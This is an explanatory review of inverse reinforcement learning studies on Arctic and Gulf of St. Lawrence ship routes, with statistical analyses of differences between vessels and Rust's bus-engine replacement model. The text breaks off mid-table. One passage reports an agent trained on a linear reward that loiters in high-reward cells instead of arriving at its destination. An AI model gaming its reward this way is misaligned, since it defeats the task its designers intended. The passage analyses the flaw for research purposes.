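To test this, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes from the learned rewards and measured how far they strayed from the real ones. They used the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either route to the nearest point on the other. When they solved for the routes exactly, as MCE-IRL does, AIRL's were off by 947 km and PEMIRL's by 1,030 km, about half the distance from the southern edge of the grid to the northern one. The linear model did better on complete routes, although it was the worst predictor of single moves. In six plotted examples,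 it followed the correct corridor but never stopped at the destination.

The third measure is closer to the purpose of learning a reward. The team froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, with no access to the recorded voyages, then counted how often the agent reached destinations from the test set. For PEMIRL, they inferred z once per vessel and held it constant. An agent choosing valid moves at random reached the destination 8.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for an agent trained on AIRL's reward and 59.2% for one trained on PEMIRL's. The context, which had made prediction 16.5% worse, barely changed the success rate, though PEMIRL's results varied more between training runs (a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, against 1.1 for AIRL).

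The policy that PEMIRL trained alongside the reward reached the destination in only 4.2% of episodes, which is worse than random movement. A new agent trained on the same reward reached it about fourteen times as often. Poor behaviour from an adversarially trained policy therefore does not show that the reward is poor.

With the linear reward, the new agent's success rate rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%, because the agent learned to collect more reward by loitering in valuable cells than by arriving. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a cell that gives one unit per step yields a discounted total of nearly 100 units to an agent that stays there until the step limit. The recorded ships never loitered in this way, so the flaw did little harm to the model's predictions and appeared only when an agent began to optimise the reward.

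However, reaching the destination is a fairly easy test because the state already includes the distance and bearing to it. Any reward that favours getting closer could produce a good score, whether or not it captures how crews weigh ice against distance. The team's results with GAIL support this reading. GAIL is not designed to recover a reward, but a new agent trained on its frozen discriminator reached the destination 61.7% of the time, slightly more often than with AIRL or PEMIRL. The grid and the rules of movement also stayed the same, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the ant's body in their test. The equal scores for AIRL and PEMIRL are good evidence that z is unnecessary for finding the port, but weak evidence about whether it is needed for anything subtler.

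### More models and no single winner

Besides the three main methods, the team ran AIRL in its original form, with the reward split into a state-only part and a shaping part, and the original PEMIRL code. They also trained pure imitation models, which predict moves without learning a reward. The simplest, behaviour cloning, is a neural network that maps the current state to a probability for each move. The two sequence models, a transformer and an LSTM, also use what happened earlier in the voyage.

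| Model | Score per decision (nats) | New agent reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid move | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| MCE-IRL | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| AIRL | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| AIRL, original form | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | −1.26 | No reward to test |
| Transformer | −0.93 | No reward to test |
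| LSTM | −0.82 | No reward to test |

Neither the best predictor nor the model with the best reward uses a vessel context. The models with no reward predict best, and the LSTM is the best choice for forecasting a ship's next position. The original form of AIRL is a middling predictor, but it learned the best reward for training a navigation system. With that state-only reward, a new agent reached its destination 80.9% of the time.

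The LSTM's lead deserves more attention than the study gives it, because it bears on where the missing information lies. Behaviour cloning uses only the current state and scores −1.26. The LSTM scores −0.82, which means a 55% higher typical probability for each move. By the study's own standard, some of this lead could come from capacity, since an LSTM is a different and perhaps more capable network. But the gap is several times larger than any effect of context, in either direction.

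If history does account for most of it, then the twenty features omit something about the past that affects the next move, and the Markov assumption behind all three reward models is wrong for these data. This would be unsurprising, because the state omits the ship's current heading and ships tend to hold their course. On a hexagonal grid, a straight course that falls between two of the six directions becomes a regular zigzag, which is much easier to predict with the last few moves than without them. The ice data are monthly averages that don't show individual floes, so a detour around one also makes sense only when the earlier moves are known.

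None of this is a lasting trait of the vessel. Headings and detours change during a voyage, so a z inferred from three other voyages and held constant cannot represent them. The team similarly suggest that operators' intentions may call for policies that take history into account, or for explicit beliefs about what is hidden, rather than a fixed context per vessel. The shared reward therefore misses information in the Arctic data, but that information seems to concern changes within voyages more than differences between ships.

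### The original PEMIRL code

One result in the table appears to contradict the main finding. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues adapted their PEMIRL from Chen and colleagues' later code, but they also tried Yu and colleagues' original implementation, which scored −1.288 per decision and −1.141 per vessel. The per-vessel score gives a model with a latent context a gain of exp(0.300) − 1, or 35%, over AIRL's −1.441. The original implementation's generated routes were also much better, straying 177 km from the real ones and reaching the destination 53% of the time.

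The team attribute the better likelihood to another part of the method, an imitation objective that Yu and colleagues had added to speed up training. This objective directly raises the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated moves. Its weight is small, 0.01, but it trains the policy on almost exactly the quantity that held-out log-likelihood measures. The original code scored −1.288, close to the −1.26 of behaviour cloning, which only imitates and has no context. If the context had supplied extra information about each vessel, one would expect the original code to do better than behaviour cloning, but it did slightly worse. The team also report that the variance of the inferred contexts collapsed during training.

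This explanation is plausible, but the team do not report the run that would settle it, a capacity-matched control that removes z from the original code and keeps the imitation term. Nor do they report a run that adds the imitation term to AIRL. Without these runs, the claim that context contributed nothing to the −1.288 rests on that score's similarity to the behaviour-cloning score, which is suggestive at best.

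The original code did not produce a dependable reward. New agents trained on the learned reward reached the destination 35% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three runs. In one run the figure was 9.3%, hardly better than random movement. The learned rewards had grown to magnitudes of about 1,000, and adding a shaping term based on the value of each state raised the average to 43%, so the rewards contained some usable signal but were badly scaled. The team also had to make compromises to run the code. For instance, it needs trajectories of a fixed length, so they cut or padded every voyage to 100 steps, which shortened about a quarter of them.

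The two versions of PEMIRL differ by 0.33 nats per decision, more than twice the 0.13 that separates PEMIRL from AIRL. Implementation details evidently matter more here than whether the model has a context. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents to compare more than 50 implementation choices, which researchers rarely test together. They also found that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that methods evaluated only on artificial data may perform badly on human data. PEMIRL clearly succeeded in simulation but came second in the Arctic, which is consistent with that finding, although the Arctic task differs from the mazes in many other ways.

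### A second region

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues repeated the three-way comparison in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, using 3,223 voyages by 603 vessels in 2024. They had no environmental data for this part of the study, so the models' only inputs were positions, destinations and vessel facts. They trained each model only once.

| Model | Arctic, score per decision | Gulf, score per decision |
|---|---|---|
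| MCE-IRL | −1.757 | −1.366 |
| AIRL | −1.492 | −1.285 |
| PEMIRL | −1.620 | −1.422 |

The changes in score from one model to the next can be compared across regions, although the scores themselves cannot, because the grids and features differ. The nonlinear reward raises the score by 8.5% in the Gulf and by 30% in the Arctic, on the same per-decision measure. Adding context lowers it by 12.8% in the Gulf and 12% in the Arctic. On Gulf voyages from later months, the nonlinear reward raises the score by 3.7% and adding context lowers it by 12.5%.

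The order of the models in the Gulf only partly matches the order in the Arctic, though the paper describes them as matching. AIRL is first in both regions, but in the Gulf PEMIRL falls below the linear model and comes last. Comparing only the linear model and PEMIRL would therefore have shown a 5% loss from context in the Gulf but a 15% to 26% gain in the Arctic, depending on which average is used. The most useful result of the replication is that PEMIRL does worse than AIRL, the proper control, by about the same amount in both regions.

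The smaller gain from a nonlinear reward is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The Gulf voyages met no ice, which should mean fewer complicated trade-offs, and the team had expected a smaller gain for that reason. The Gulf models also had no weather or ocean data, and having fewer features to combine might alone have reduced the gain.

### Limits of the comparison

The Arctic results are averages over three training runs, each with a different random seed. The gap between AIRL and PEMIRL is 0.128 nats per decision, which is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 across runs. But all three runs used the same 41 test vessels, so these standard deviations don't account for the choice of vessels, and a different 41 could have given a somewhat different gap.

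A more serious concern is that the comparison may not have tested PEMIRL at its best. Its information term was unstable on the grid because the sum of rewards along a voyage can grow without limit. The team capped that sum, limited the size of the training updates, delayed the training of the inference network, and cut the term's weight to 0.01, a tenth of the value that Yu and colleagues used. Some changes of this kind were clearly necessary, but the changes also weakened the part of the method that makes z informative. This version of PEMIRL failed to recover even the sailing styles that the team had planted in partly simulated voyages. The comparison is sound evidence that this implementation adds nothing to a good shared reward, but it doesn't show whether a better-trained context would.

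Three voyages per vessel may also be too few. A crew's habits could take ten or twenty voyages to detect, especially when most moves follow the channel. The team suggest that context might work better if it described a route, a cargo, a company or a season instead of a vessel.

The largest omission is speed. In these models, a ship chooses only a direction, so crossing a cell in half an hour counts as the same move as crossing it in three hours. Yet these vessels differ most in speed, and preferences about fuel, punctuality or risk would probably be easiest to see there. Speed can feasibly be included. In the 2025 Gulf simulator by Vaidheeswaran and colleagues, agents chose direction and speed together, though the researchers wrote the reward by hand. Pant (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, inferred the weights on different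 risks from Arctic ships' speeds. In that model, a greater weight on ice lowers the best speed fairly consistently, while a greater weight on harm to whales changes it little. Two crews who feel differently about ice could therefore follow the same line of hexagons at different speeds, and the three-way comparison would show no difference between them.

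## Arctic shipping: what explains the differences between vessels

If a vessel context doesn't improve a model's predictions, the vessels may have no hidden differences, or the model may have failed to detect them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore also measured the differences directly, without fitting a reward. They concluded that ships behave differently mainly because they sail different routes in different ice, which a shared reward can take into account. They then examined what PEMIRL's context had encoded, hid the vessel features from the models, and added artificial sailing styles to test whether the models would detect them. They preregistered only the feature-hiding experiment and developed the direct measurements after the main experiments.

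### How much the vessels differ

The team described each voyage by five numbers: its straightness (the direct distance from origin to destination divided by the distance sailed), the average change of heading per step, the average speed, the variation in speed, and the share of steps spent loitering below half a knot. To measure how much these numbers depend on the vessel, they used eta-squared:

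η² = SS_between / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each voyage's value and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum after replacing each voyage's value with its vessel's average. η² for speed would be 1 if every vessel always kept to its own fixed speed, and 0 if all vessels had the same average speed.

| Voyages grouped by | η² |
|---|---|
| Vessel | 0.330 |
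| Size class | 0.085 |
| Vessel subtype | 0.019 |
| Cargo ship or tanker | 0.007 |

These figures cover 3,018 voyages by 195 vessels. Only part of the gap between 0.330 and 0.085 can be evidence that ships consistently differ in ways their size doesn't explain, because some of the gap is automatic. Each ship stays in one size class, so grouping by vessel splits the size classes into smaller groups, which can never lower η².

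Chance also contributes. If the 3,018 voyages were assigned at random to 195 imaginary vessels, the vessels' averages would still differ a little, and η² would average (195 − 1)/(3,018 − 1), or about 0.06. That is a medium effect by the conventional benchmarks, which Lakens (2013) lists in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* as 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large, though he recommends using them only as a last resort.

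A corrected version, epsilon-squared, removes the part expected by chance. With N voyages and k vessels, it is

ε² = 1 − (1 − η²)(N − 1)/(N − k)

which lowers the vessel figure from 0.33 to 0.28. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences. The team also calculated corrected values and found that they ranked the groupings in the same order.

To find out which of the five numbers differ most, the team used a ratio of variances:

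F = Var_between / Var_within

Var_between measures how much the vessels' averages vary, and Var_within measures how much voyages by the same vessel vary. F here is the first divided by the second. The usual F statistic from analysis of variance (ANOVA) also accounts for the number of voyages behind each average, so with n voyages per vessel it is n times this ratio. If the vessels were interchangeable, the usual statistic would be about 1 and the ratio about 1/n. The team included only the 123 vessels with at least five voyages, so chance would produce a ratio averaging at most 0.2.

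The last column below shows each ratio as the equivalent η², which is F/(1 + F) when all vessels have the same number of voyages.

| Measure | Variance ratio F, by vessel | Equivalent η² |
|---|---|---|
| Straightness | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Change of heading | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Average speed | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| Variation in speed | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Loitering | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Average speed clearly stands out. The team describe route shape as homogeneous across vessels because both of its ratios are 0.38 or lower. That is fair for straightness, but the ratio of 0.38 for change of heading is nearly twice the value expected by chance. Vessels therefore seem to differ modestly in how much they turn, which matters because the reward models cover only direction.

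### Grouping by route

Ships on different routes face different channels, distances and ice, so differences between vessels may be due to differences between routes. Grouping the voyages by origin and destination instead of by vessel raised the overall variance ratio from 0.83 to 2.45.

The 0.83 is the simple average of the five ratios in the table, and speed contributes three fifths of it. If the 2.45 is the same kind of average, it is likely to be high because ships sailing between the same two ports have to go around the same headlands, which makes their straightness and turning similar. The comparison shows that route matters more than vessel overall, but not that it matters more for speed, where the vessels differ most.

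The team's next analysis did include speed. This time they took 330 voyages on 82 routes that each had at least three voyages, subtracted the route's average from each voyage's values, and grouped the voyages by vessel again. The overall variance ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.23, and the ratio for speed fell from 3.66 to 0.44. They concluded that the apparent vessel effect mainly reflects which routes the vessels sail.

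They suggest sea ice as the underlying cause, because ships cross the same corridor quickly in open water and slowly in heavy ice. In the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, none of their groupings had a ratio above 1. This explanation is reasonable, but subtracting route averages doesn't test it, because that removes the typical ice on a route but not the differences in ice between voyages. The Gulf result is also weaker than it looks, since a ratio below 1 can still be well above chance.

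### How subtracting route averages can hide a vessel effect

Suppose Vessel A makes two voyages, at 10 and 12 knots, and Vessel B makes two, at 14 and 16 knots. Their average speeds are 11 and 15 knots, a difference of 4 knots. The difference after subtracting the route averages depends on which vessel sailed which route.

| | Speed (knots) | Route if each vessel has its own | Speed minus route average | Route if the vessels share both | Speed minus route average |
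|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel A | 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Vessel A | 12 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Vessel B | 14 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Vessel B | 16 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +2 |

If each vessel sails only its own route, the route's average speed is also the vessel's average speed. Subtracting it leaves both vessels averaging zero, whether the 4-knot difference came from more ice on Route 1 or from a weaker engine or a more cautious captain on Vessel A. If both vessels sail both routes, the whole difference remains.

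Subtracting route averages can shrink the difference between vessels even when their routes partly overlap. Suppose that Vessel A always sails at 10 knots and makes three voyages on Route 1 and one on Route 2, while Vessel B always sails at 14 knots and makes one voyage on Route 1 and three on Route 2. The route has no effect on speed, but the route averages are 11 and 13 knots, and subtracting them reduces the difference between the vessels from 4 knots to 3.

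In the Arctic data, the vessel ratios fell to 0.23 and 0.44 instead of zero, so at least some vessels must have shared routes. The fall is good evidence for the team's conclusion if most routes had several vessels, but if most had only one, a fall of this size would be expected whether or not the vessels themselves differed.

Fitting vessel effects and route effects together avoids the shrinkage. In the partly overlapping example, the joint fit would give the full 4 knots to the vessels and nothing to the routes. Economists use this approach to separate the effects of managers from those of the firms they run. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked top managers across firms, because the effect of a manager who never moves cannot be distinguished from the firm's. *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance* applies the "connected groups" method, which Abowd,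 Kramarz and Margolis published in 1999. Managers who move link the firms, so researchers can estimate both effects. Vessels that sail several routes could link the routes in the same way. Without such vessels, a joint fit could not separate the two effects either.

One could also object to removing the route effect at all. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, discusses the same problem in animals that stay in their own patch of habitat. Repeatability is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals, whatever causes them. Controlling for the patch can be seen as removing a bias, or as introducing one, because in a territorial species an animal's inherited traits may determine which patch it wins. Wilson prefers to treat the controlled figure as an equally valid answer to a different question, namely how much individuals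 would differ if they all lived in the same environment.

Removing the route effect makes sense for the reward models in the Arctic study, because they take the destination as given. But an operator who dislikes ice might accept only contracts for clear routes. Removing the route averages would also remove this preference, which a modeller would need in order to predict which contracts the operator would accept.

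### Shuffling vessel labels within routes

Even with plenty of shared routes, the remaining 0.44 for speed would be hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If the vessels in this subset made only about three voyages each, chance would give a ratio of about 0.33 before the subtraction, and probably less after it. The exact figure depends on which vessels sailed which routes.

Research on managers shows that such a figure can be misleading without a proper baseline. Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between managers explained a significant part of how firms invest, borrow and organise themselves, and interpreted this as managerial "style". Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis on artificial data that randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked. The results were generally as strong as those from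 the real data. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, also concluded that standard F-tests are inappropriate for identifying style effects.

For ships, the shuffling has to stay within each route, so that it breaks the link between vessel and speed but keeps the link between route and speed.

1. Subtract the route averages and measure how much the vessels' average speeds still differ.
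2. On each route, randomly reassign the vessel labels among its voyages. Each vessel keeps the same number of voyages on each route.
3. Measure the difference between vessels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real data.

That fraction is the p-value. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, write it as

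p = (1/|Π|) Σ_{σ∈Π} 1{ T(X_σ, Y) ≥ T(X, Y) }

Here X is the list of vessel labels, Y is the list of speeds, and T is the measure of difference. Π is the set of all shuffles σ that keep each label on its own route, and |Π| is the number of such shuffles. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. When there are too many shuffles to try, a random sample is enough.

In the four-voyage example with separate routes, shuffling changes nothing because both labels on each route are the same. The p-value is 1, which is correct because the data contain no evidence either way. With shared routes, there are four possible arrangements. Two of them give a difference of 4 knots, one in each direction, so the p-value is 0.5. If two vessels each made one voyage on each of six shared routes, there would be 64 arrangements. If one vessel was slower on all six routes, only 2 of those arrangements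 would give a difference as large as the observed one, and the p-value would be 0.03.

The test's power therefore depends on how many routes are each sailed by several vessels. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, that shuffling within groups gives an exact test when the conditioning variable, here the route, takes the same value many times. They also proved that no valid test can have much power if repeated values are very rare.

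The test also assumes that voyages on the same route took place under similar conditions. But a vessel may meet ice in July and open water in September, so if one vessel always sailed in July, the effect of ice could look like a difference between vessels. Grouping voyages by both route and ice would fix this but leave fewer voyages to shuffle in each group. Chen, Hore and Barber show that if conditions affect behaviour smoothly, even groups of two reduce the test's power by at most a constant factor. A researcher could therefore pair voyages by different vessels on the same route in the most similar ice, and randomly swap the vessel labels within each pair.

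Consecutive voyages by the same vessel often share weather, cargo and crew, so treating them as independent would make the p-value too small. Swapping whole seasons instead of single voyages would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to swap.

### What the context had learned

The team also examined the contexts that PEMIRL inferred for the 41 test vessels, using one of its three training runs. They first checked whether the model was using the context, z. Changing z with the state and action fixed made the reward vary 60% as much as changing the state and action with z fixed, so the reward certainly depended on z.

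That figure doesn't show how much z affects behaviour. If one vessel's context raised the reward equally for every move in every cell, it would change the reward a great deal but hardly change the choice of direction. Scoring each vessel's voyages using another vessel's context would be more informative. If the score stayed the same, z would contain nothing useful about the individual vessel, however strongly it affected the reward.

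The team then fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to predict the nine recorded vessel facts from the eight numbers in z. Those numbers accounted for 63% of the variation in the facts (R² = 0.63). When the team retrained PEMIRL without the facts in the state, R² fell to 0.14.

These values also need correcting for chance. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* explains that in a one-way ANOVA, η² is the model's R² and ε² is the adjusted R², so the same correction applies here. If z were pure noise, a regression with 8 predictors and 41 vessels would give an average R² of 8/40, or 0.20, on the data used to fit it. Cross-validation, which fits the regression on some vessels and scores it on others, would remove this inflation, but the study's description of the probe does not mention it.

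| | R² | Adjusted R², if the probe was not cross-validated |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel facts in the state | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vessel facts hidden | 0.14 | −0.08 |

The 0.63 is therefore solid. The team interpret the 0.14 as confirmation that z can identify vessel facts from more than their presence in the state, but unless they did cross-validate, it doesn't support this, because noise alone would be expected to produce a higher value.

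The fall from 0.63 to 0.14 helps explain where the information came from. PEMIRL infers z from states that normally include the nine vessel facts, so its inference network could copy them. When those facts were hidden, the network had to infer them from the ship's movements, and it largely failed.

The probe's high R² shows that z encodes recorded facts such as the ship's size and engine, but some of z's eight numbers could still represent something unrecorded. To check this, one would predict z from the recorded facts, then test whether the part of z that those facts don't explain improves predictions on new voyages.

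### Hiding the vessel facts

In the preregistered experiment, the team tested whether a latent context could make up for missing information. They removed the nine vessel facts from the state, leaving eleven features, and retrained all three models. If PEMIRL could infer the missing facts from behaviour, its performance should have improved relative to that of AIRL, the shared-reward model with the same architecture.

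| Model | Score per vessel, all 20 features (nats) | Score per vessel, vessel facts hidden (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MCE-IRL | −1.852 | −2.083 |
| AIRL | −1.441 | −1.383 |
| PEMIRL | −1.621 | −1.566 |

PEMIRL did worse than AIRL, by 0.180 nats with the vessel facts and by 0.183 nats without them. The result was similar when every decision counted equally.

AIRL's score improved by 0.058 nats when the vessel facts, nearly half of its features, were removed. That is about as much as scores varied between training runs, so AIRL evidently did not need these facts to predict the directions of unfamiliar ships. This left PEMIRL no useful information to recover. Although PEMIRL did not improve on AIRL here, it might still be able to compensate for a more important omission.

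AIRL predicted just as well without vessel facts, so its ability to combine them with ice and position is less likely to explain its success. Its advantage over the linear model must come mostly from how it uses the other features or from the different training method.

The linear model's loss of 0.231 nats is puzzling, because the team argue that vessel facts, which stay constant throughout a voyage, cannot affect the choices made during it. This is true when all voyages have a fixed length. But if a voyage ends when the vessel reaches its destination, a constant reward per step affects whether it is better to arrive or keep sailing. The linear model may have used the vessel facts this way.

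### Planted sailing styles

The team's most important check used voyages with known hidden differences. They took the reward learned by MCE-IRL and created two styles by adding a bonus for northern positions in one and for southern positions in the other. For each of five values of λ, the strength of this preference, they generated about 960 voyages by 40 artificial vessels. They trained the models on 30 vessels and tested them on the other 10.

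| Strength λ | Share of variation explained by style (η²) | PEMIRL (nats) | AIRL (nats) | PEMIRL's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | −1.435 | −1.342 | 0.093 |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | −1.394 | −1.308 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | −1.447 | −1.285 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 23.4% | −1.435 | −1.364 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 32.1% | −1.420 | −1.316 | 0.104 |

PEMIRL performed worse than AIRL at every strength, including those at which the vessels had hidden preferences. One reason is that knowing a vessel's style barely helped predict its moves. When the team gave an imitation model the true style labels at the greatest strength, its score improved by only 0.031 nats per decision, which raises the typical probability of the actual move by 3%. Yet the styles explained 32% of the variation in the voyage descriptions, almost the same share that vessel identity explains in the real data.

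A preference for a northern or southern corridor affects only a few decisions, since both kinds of ship follow the same channel most of the time. Knowing the true label adds an average of only 0.031 nats per decision, but over 85 decisions, the average length of a real test voyage, that would come to 2.6 nats and make the whole voyage about 14 times as probable. Hidden preferences can therefore matter for predicting a ship's corridor while barely affecting the study's main score.

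In the second experiment, the team gave the artificial vessels habits of favouring certain compass directions, which affected many more decisions and so left more room for improvement. When these habits were strongest, knowing the true labels improved prediction by 0.133 nats per decision, a 14% gain in the typical probability of the observed choice. Over 85 decisions this comes to more than 11 nats, so a single voyage should usually be enough to identify a vessel's style.

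PEMIRL still did not recover the style. A classifier given PEMIRL's context identified the style correctly 50% of the time, which is chance for two styles. PEMIRL scored −1.600, compared with −1.480 for AIRL. Increasing the weight of the information term from 0.01 to 0.1 raised PEMIRL's score by about 0.06 nats, only half of the gap.

These experiments used one training run and ten test vessels, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But they show that PEMIRL's failure on the real voyages is not by itself evidence that the ships have no hidden differences, because PEMIRL trailed AIRL by a similar amount with or without a hidden style. The gap was 0.093 nats when there was no hidden style, 0.120 when there was a strong and detectable one, and 0.128 on the real data.

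The real vessels' identities are known, so researchers could look for hidden differences without PEMIRL. They could train an imitation model with and without vessel identity as an input, limiting how far each vessel can depart from the average, and test both versions on later voyages by the same ships. The study already has the data for this, since its 168 voyages from later months include 32 of the training vessels. If knowing the ship improved the predictions, that would suggest PEMIRL had missed a real difference between vessels. No improvement would be much better evidence than PEMIRL's score that the recorded state is enough to predict direction.

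## Bus engines and sepsis care: rewards that depend on recorded facts

Recorded facts about the vessels did little to predict a ship's direction, but in other settings the reward depends on such facts. A manager may keep an engine longer if a replacement costs more, and a doctor may aim for a higher blood pressure in one patient than in another. A shared reward r(s,x) that takes the recorded facts x as an input can represent this without a hidden variable. The simplest version fits separate parameters to each recorded group, and a more general one learns how the reward changes with the facts.

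### One manager and four groups of buses

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust focused on 104 of them, divided into four groups by make and model. The company bought groups 1 to 3 between 1979 and 1983, and group 4 in 1975.

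Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The state s is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles, and the reward is a cost with its sign reversed:

r(s, keep) = −0.001 θ s

r(s, replace) = −RC

RC is the cost of replacing an engine. θ sets how quickly the monthly running cost rises with mileage, counting repairs and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. The model has no term for the basic monthly cost of running a bus. Zurcher pays that cost whichever action he takes, so his choices contain no information about it.

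Each action also has a private shock that Zurcher could see but Rust could not. A driver might report that a bus was running smoothly, or the workshop might have no free bays. Without these shocks, the model would predict replacement at the same mileage every time, but actual replacements occurred at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives the soft-optimal policy with α = 1, and set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999.

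| | Groups 1–3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | 67 | 37 |
| Engine replacements | 27 | 33 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated RC (standard error) | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Estimated θ (standard error) | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |

The newer buses' engines cost about a quarter more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles sooner. The estimates of θ offer an explanation. Dividing the actual replacement cost by RC converts the model's units into dollars, and Rust calculated that monthly running costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with $1.70 on the older ones. (The printed estimates actually give $3.91 for the newer buses, which makes no difference to the argument.)

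Zurcher made all of these decisions, so the difference between groups cannot come from two people with different preferences. It comes from the buses, or at least from the costs Zurcher associated with them. A modeller who treated each bus as a separate demonstrator and inferred a latent context for it would probably have sorted the buses by make, which the company's records already show. However, the newer buses' records cover only the later years, so a change in Zurcher's own standards over the decade could also look like a difference between groups.

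Rust also checked the fitted model with the demonstrator, which few studies can do. He asked Zurcher which of several curves best described how his chance of replacing an engine rose with mileage. Zurcher chose the curves from the linear cost function above and a similar one based on the square root of mileage.

### A likelihood-ratio test across recorded groups

To decide which buses could share parameters, Rust used the likelihood-ratio statistic:

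LR = 2 (ℓ_separate − ℓ_pooled)

Here ℓ_pooled is the best log-likelihood with one set of parameters for everyone, and ℓ_separate is the sum of the groups' best log-likelihoods when each has its own set. Separate sets always fit at least as well. If the groups share their parameters, then with enough data LR follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of extra parameters (the degrees of freedom). An LR far above that mean is evidence against pooling.

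Rust first tested the transition rule, meaning the probabilities that a bus moves up by zero, one or two mileage steps in a month. He then tested the full model, which includes the costs.

| What the pooled model shares | Alternative | LR | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage probabilities, groups 1–3 | Separate for each bus | 168.93 | 198 | 0.934 |
| Mileage probabilities, groups 1–4 | Separate for each bus | 338.21 | 309 | 0.121 |
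| Mileage probabilities and costs, groups 1–4 | Separate for groups 1–3 and group 4 | 85.46 | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

He concluded that groups 1, 2 and 3 could share parameters but group 4 needed its own, and that the data clearly rejected a single set for all four.

The case for pooling groups 1 to 3 is weaker than it looks. The mileage tests count three parameters per bus, but these are probabilities that must add up to one, so only two are free. With the corrected 132 degrees of freedom, the p-value for groups 1 to 3 falls from 0.93 to about 0.02. A test with separate probabilities for each group, rather than each bus, adds only four parameters. For this test, Rust's published log-likelihoods give an LR of 27.7 and a p-value of roughly 0.00001. Group 1 buses stayed in the same mileage step in 20% of months, compared with 31% for group 3 and 39% for group 2. In the test across 67 separate buses,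 more than a hundred small chance variations made this difference harder to detect.

The full model's very small p-value is also easy to misread, because it comes mostly from mileage rather than costs. Based on the published log-likelihoods, mileage accounts for 76.9 of the LR statistic of 85.46, and the replacement decisions account for 8.55. With two cost parameters, 8.55 corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, which is reasonable evidence that the costs differ but much weaker than 10⁻¹⁷ would suggest. Rust found a similar pattern when he roughly halved the mileage steps. The LR statistic rose to 237.53, although the implied costs hardly changed, and he attributed nearly all of the increase to the finer measurement of mileage.

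So the groups certainly differ in their transition rule T and probably differ in reward. The same distinction applies to any comparison of demonstrators that fits T and reward together. To find out whether rewards differ, a modeller should test the reward parameters separately while letting each group keep its own T.

The cost comparison also uses only 60 replacements. All 27 replacements among the newer buses came from group 3. Groups 1 and 2 had none, so the data could hardly show whether Zurcher saw the same costs in those groups as in group 3.

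Rust tested for leftover differences between buses by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's after accounting for mileage. It should not help if the private shocks are independent from month to month. There was no clear evidence that it helped in group 4 (p = 0.15), but there was in groups 1–3 (p = 0.004). Rust suggested lasting differences between buses as a possible cause. Splitting the fleet by recorded group may therefore have accounted for the differences in group 4 but left some among the newer buses in groups 1–3. To account for those, the modeller would have to infer both the unlabelled groups and how many there are.

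A later replication found a rounding error in the original data processing. In any month when Zurcher replaced an engine, the code recorded at least one full mileage step on the new engine, even if the bus had travelled less. The correction changed 27 of the 3,864 monthly observations for groups 1–3 and 33 of the 4,292 for group 4. The cost estimates barely changed, and the corrected log-likelihoods give an LR of 86.8 for the full model instead of 85.5.

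### A map from recorded facts to rewards

Separate parameters work for two groups of buses, but patients differ in age, weight, medical history and much else, and few patients share exactly the same facts. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, replaced the separate groups with a map from facts to reward weights. They call the facts a "context", but these are recorded facts, such as a patient's age, and not a latent context. In the basic version, the reward is

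r(s,x) = xᵀWφ(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Wᵢⱼ φⱼ(s)

where φ(s) is a list of state features and W is a table of numbers to learn. The entry Wᵢⱼ determines how much fact i changes the weight on feature j.

One of their test problems was a driving simulator in which an ambulance should care most about speed and a bus about safety. With invented numbers, W might look like this:

| | Speed | Driving off the road | Collision |
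|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
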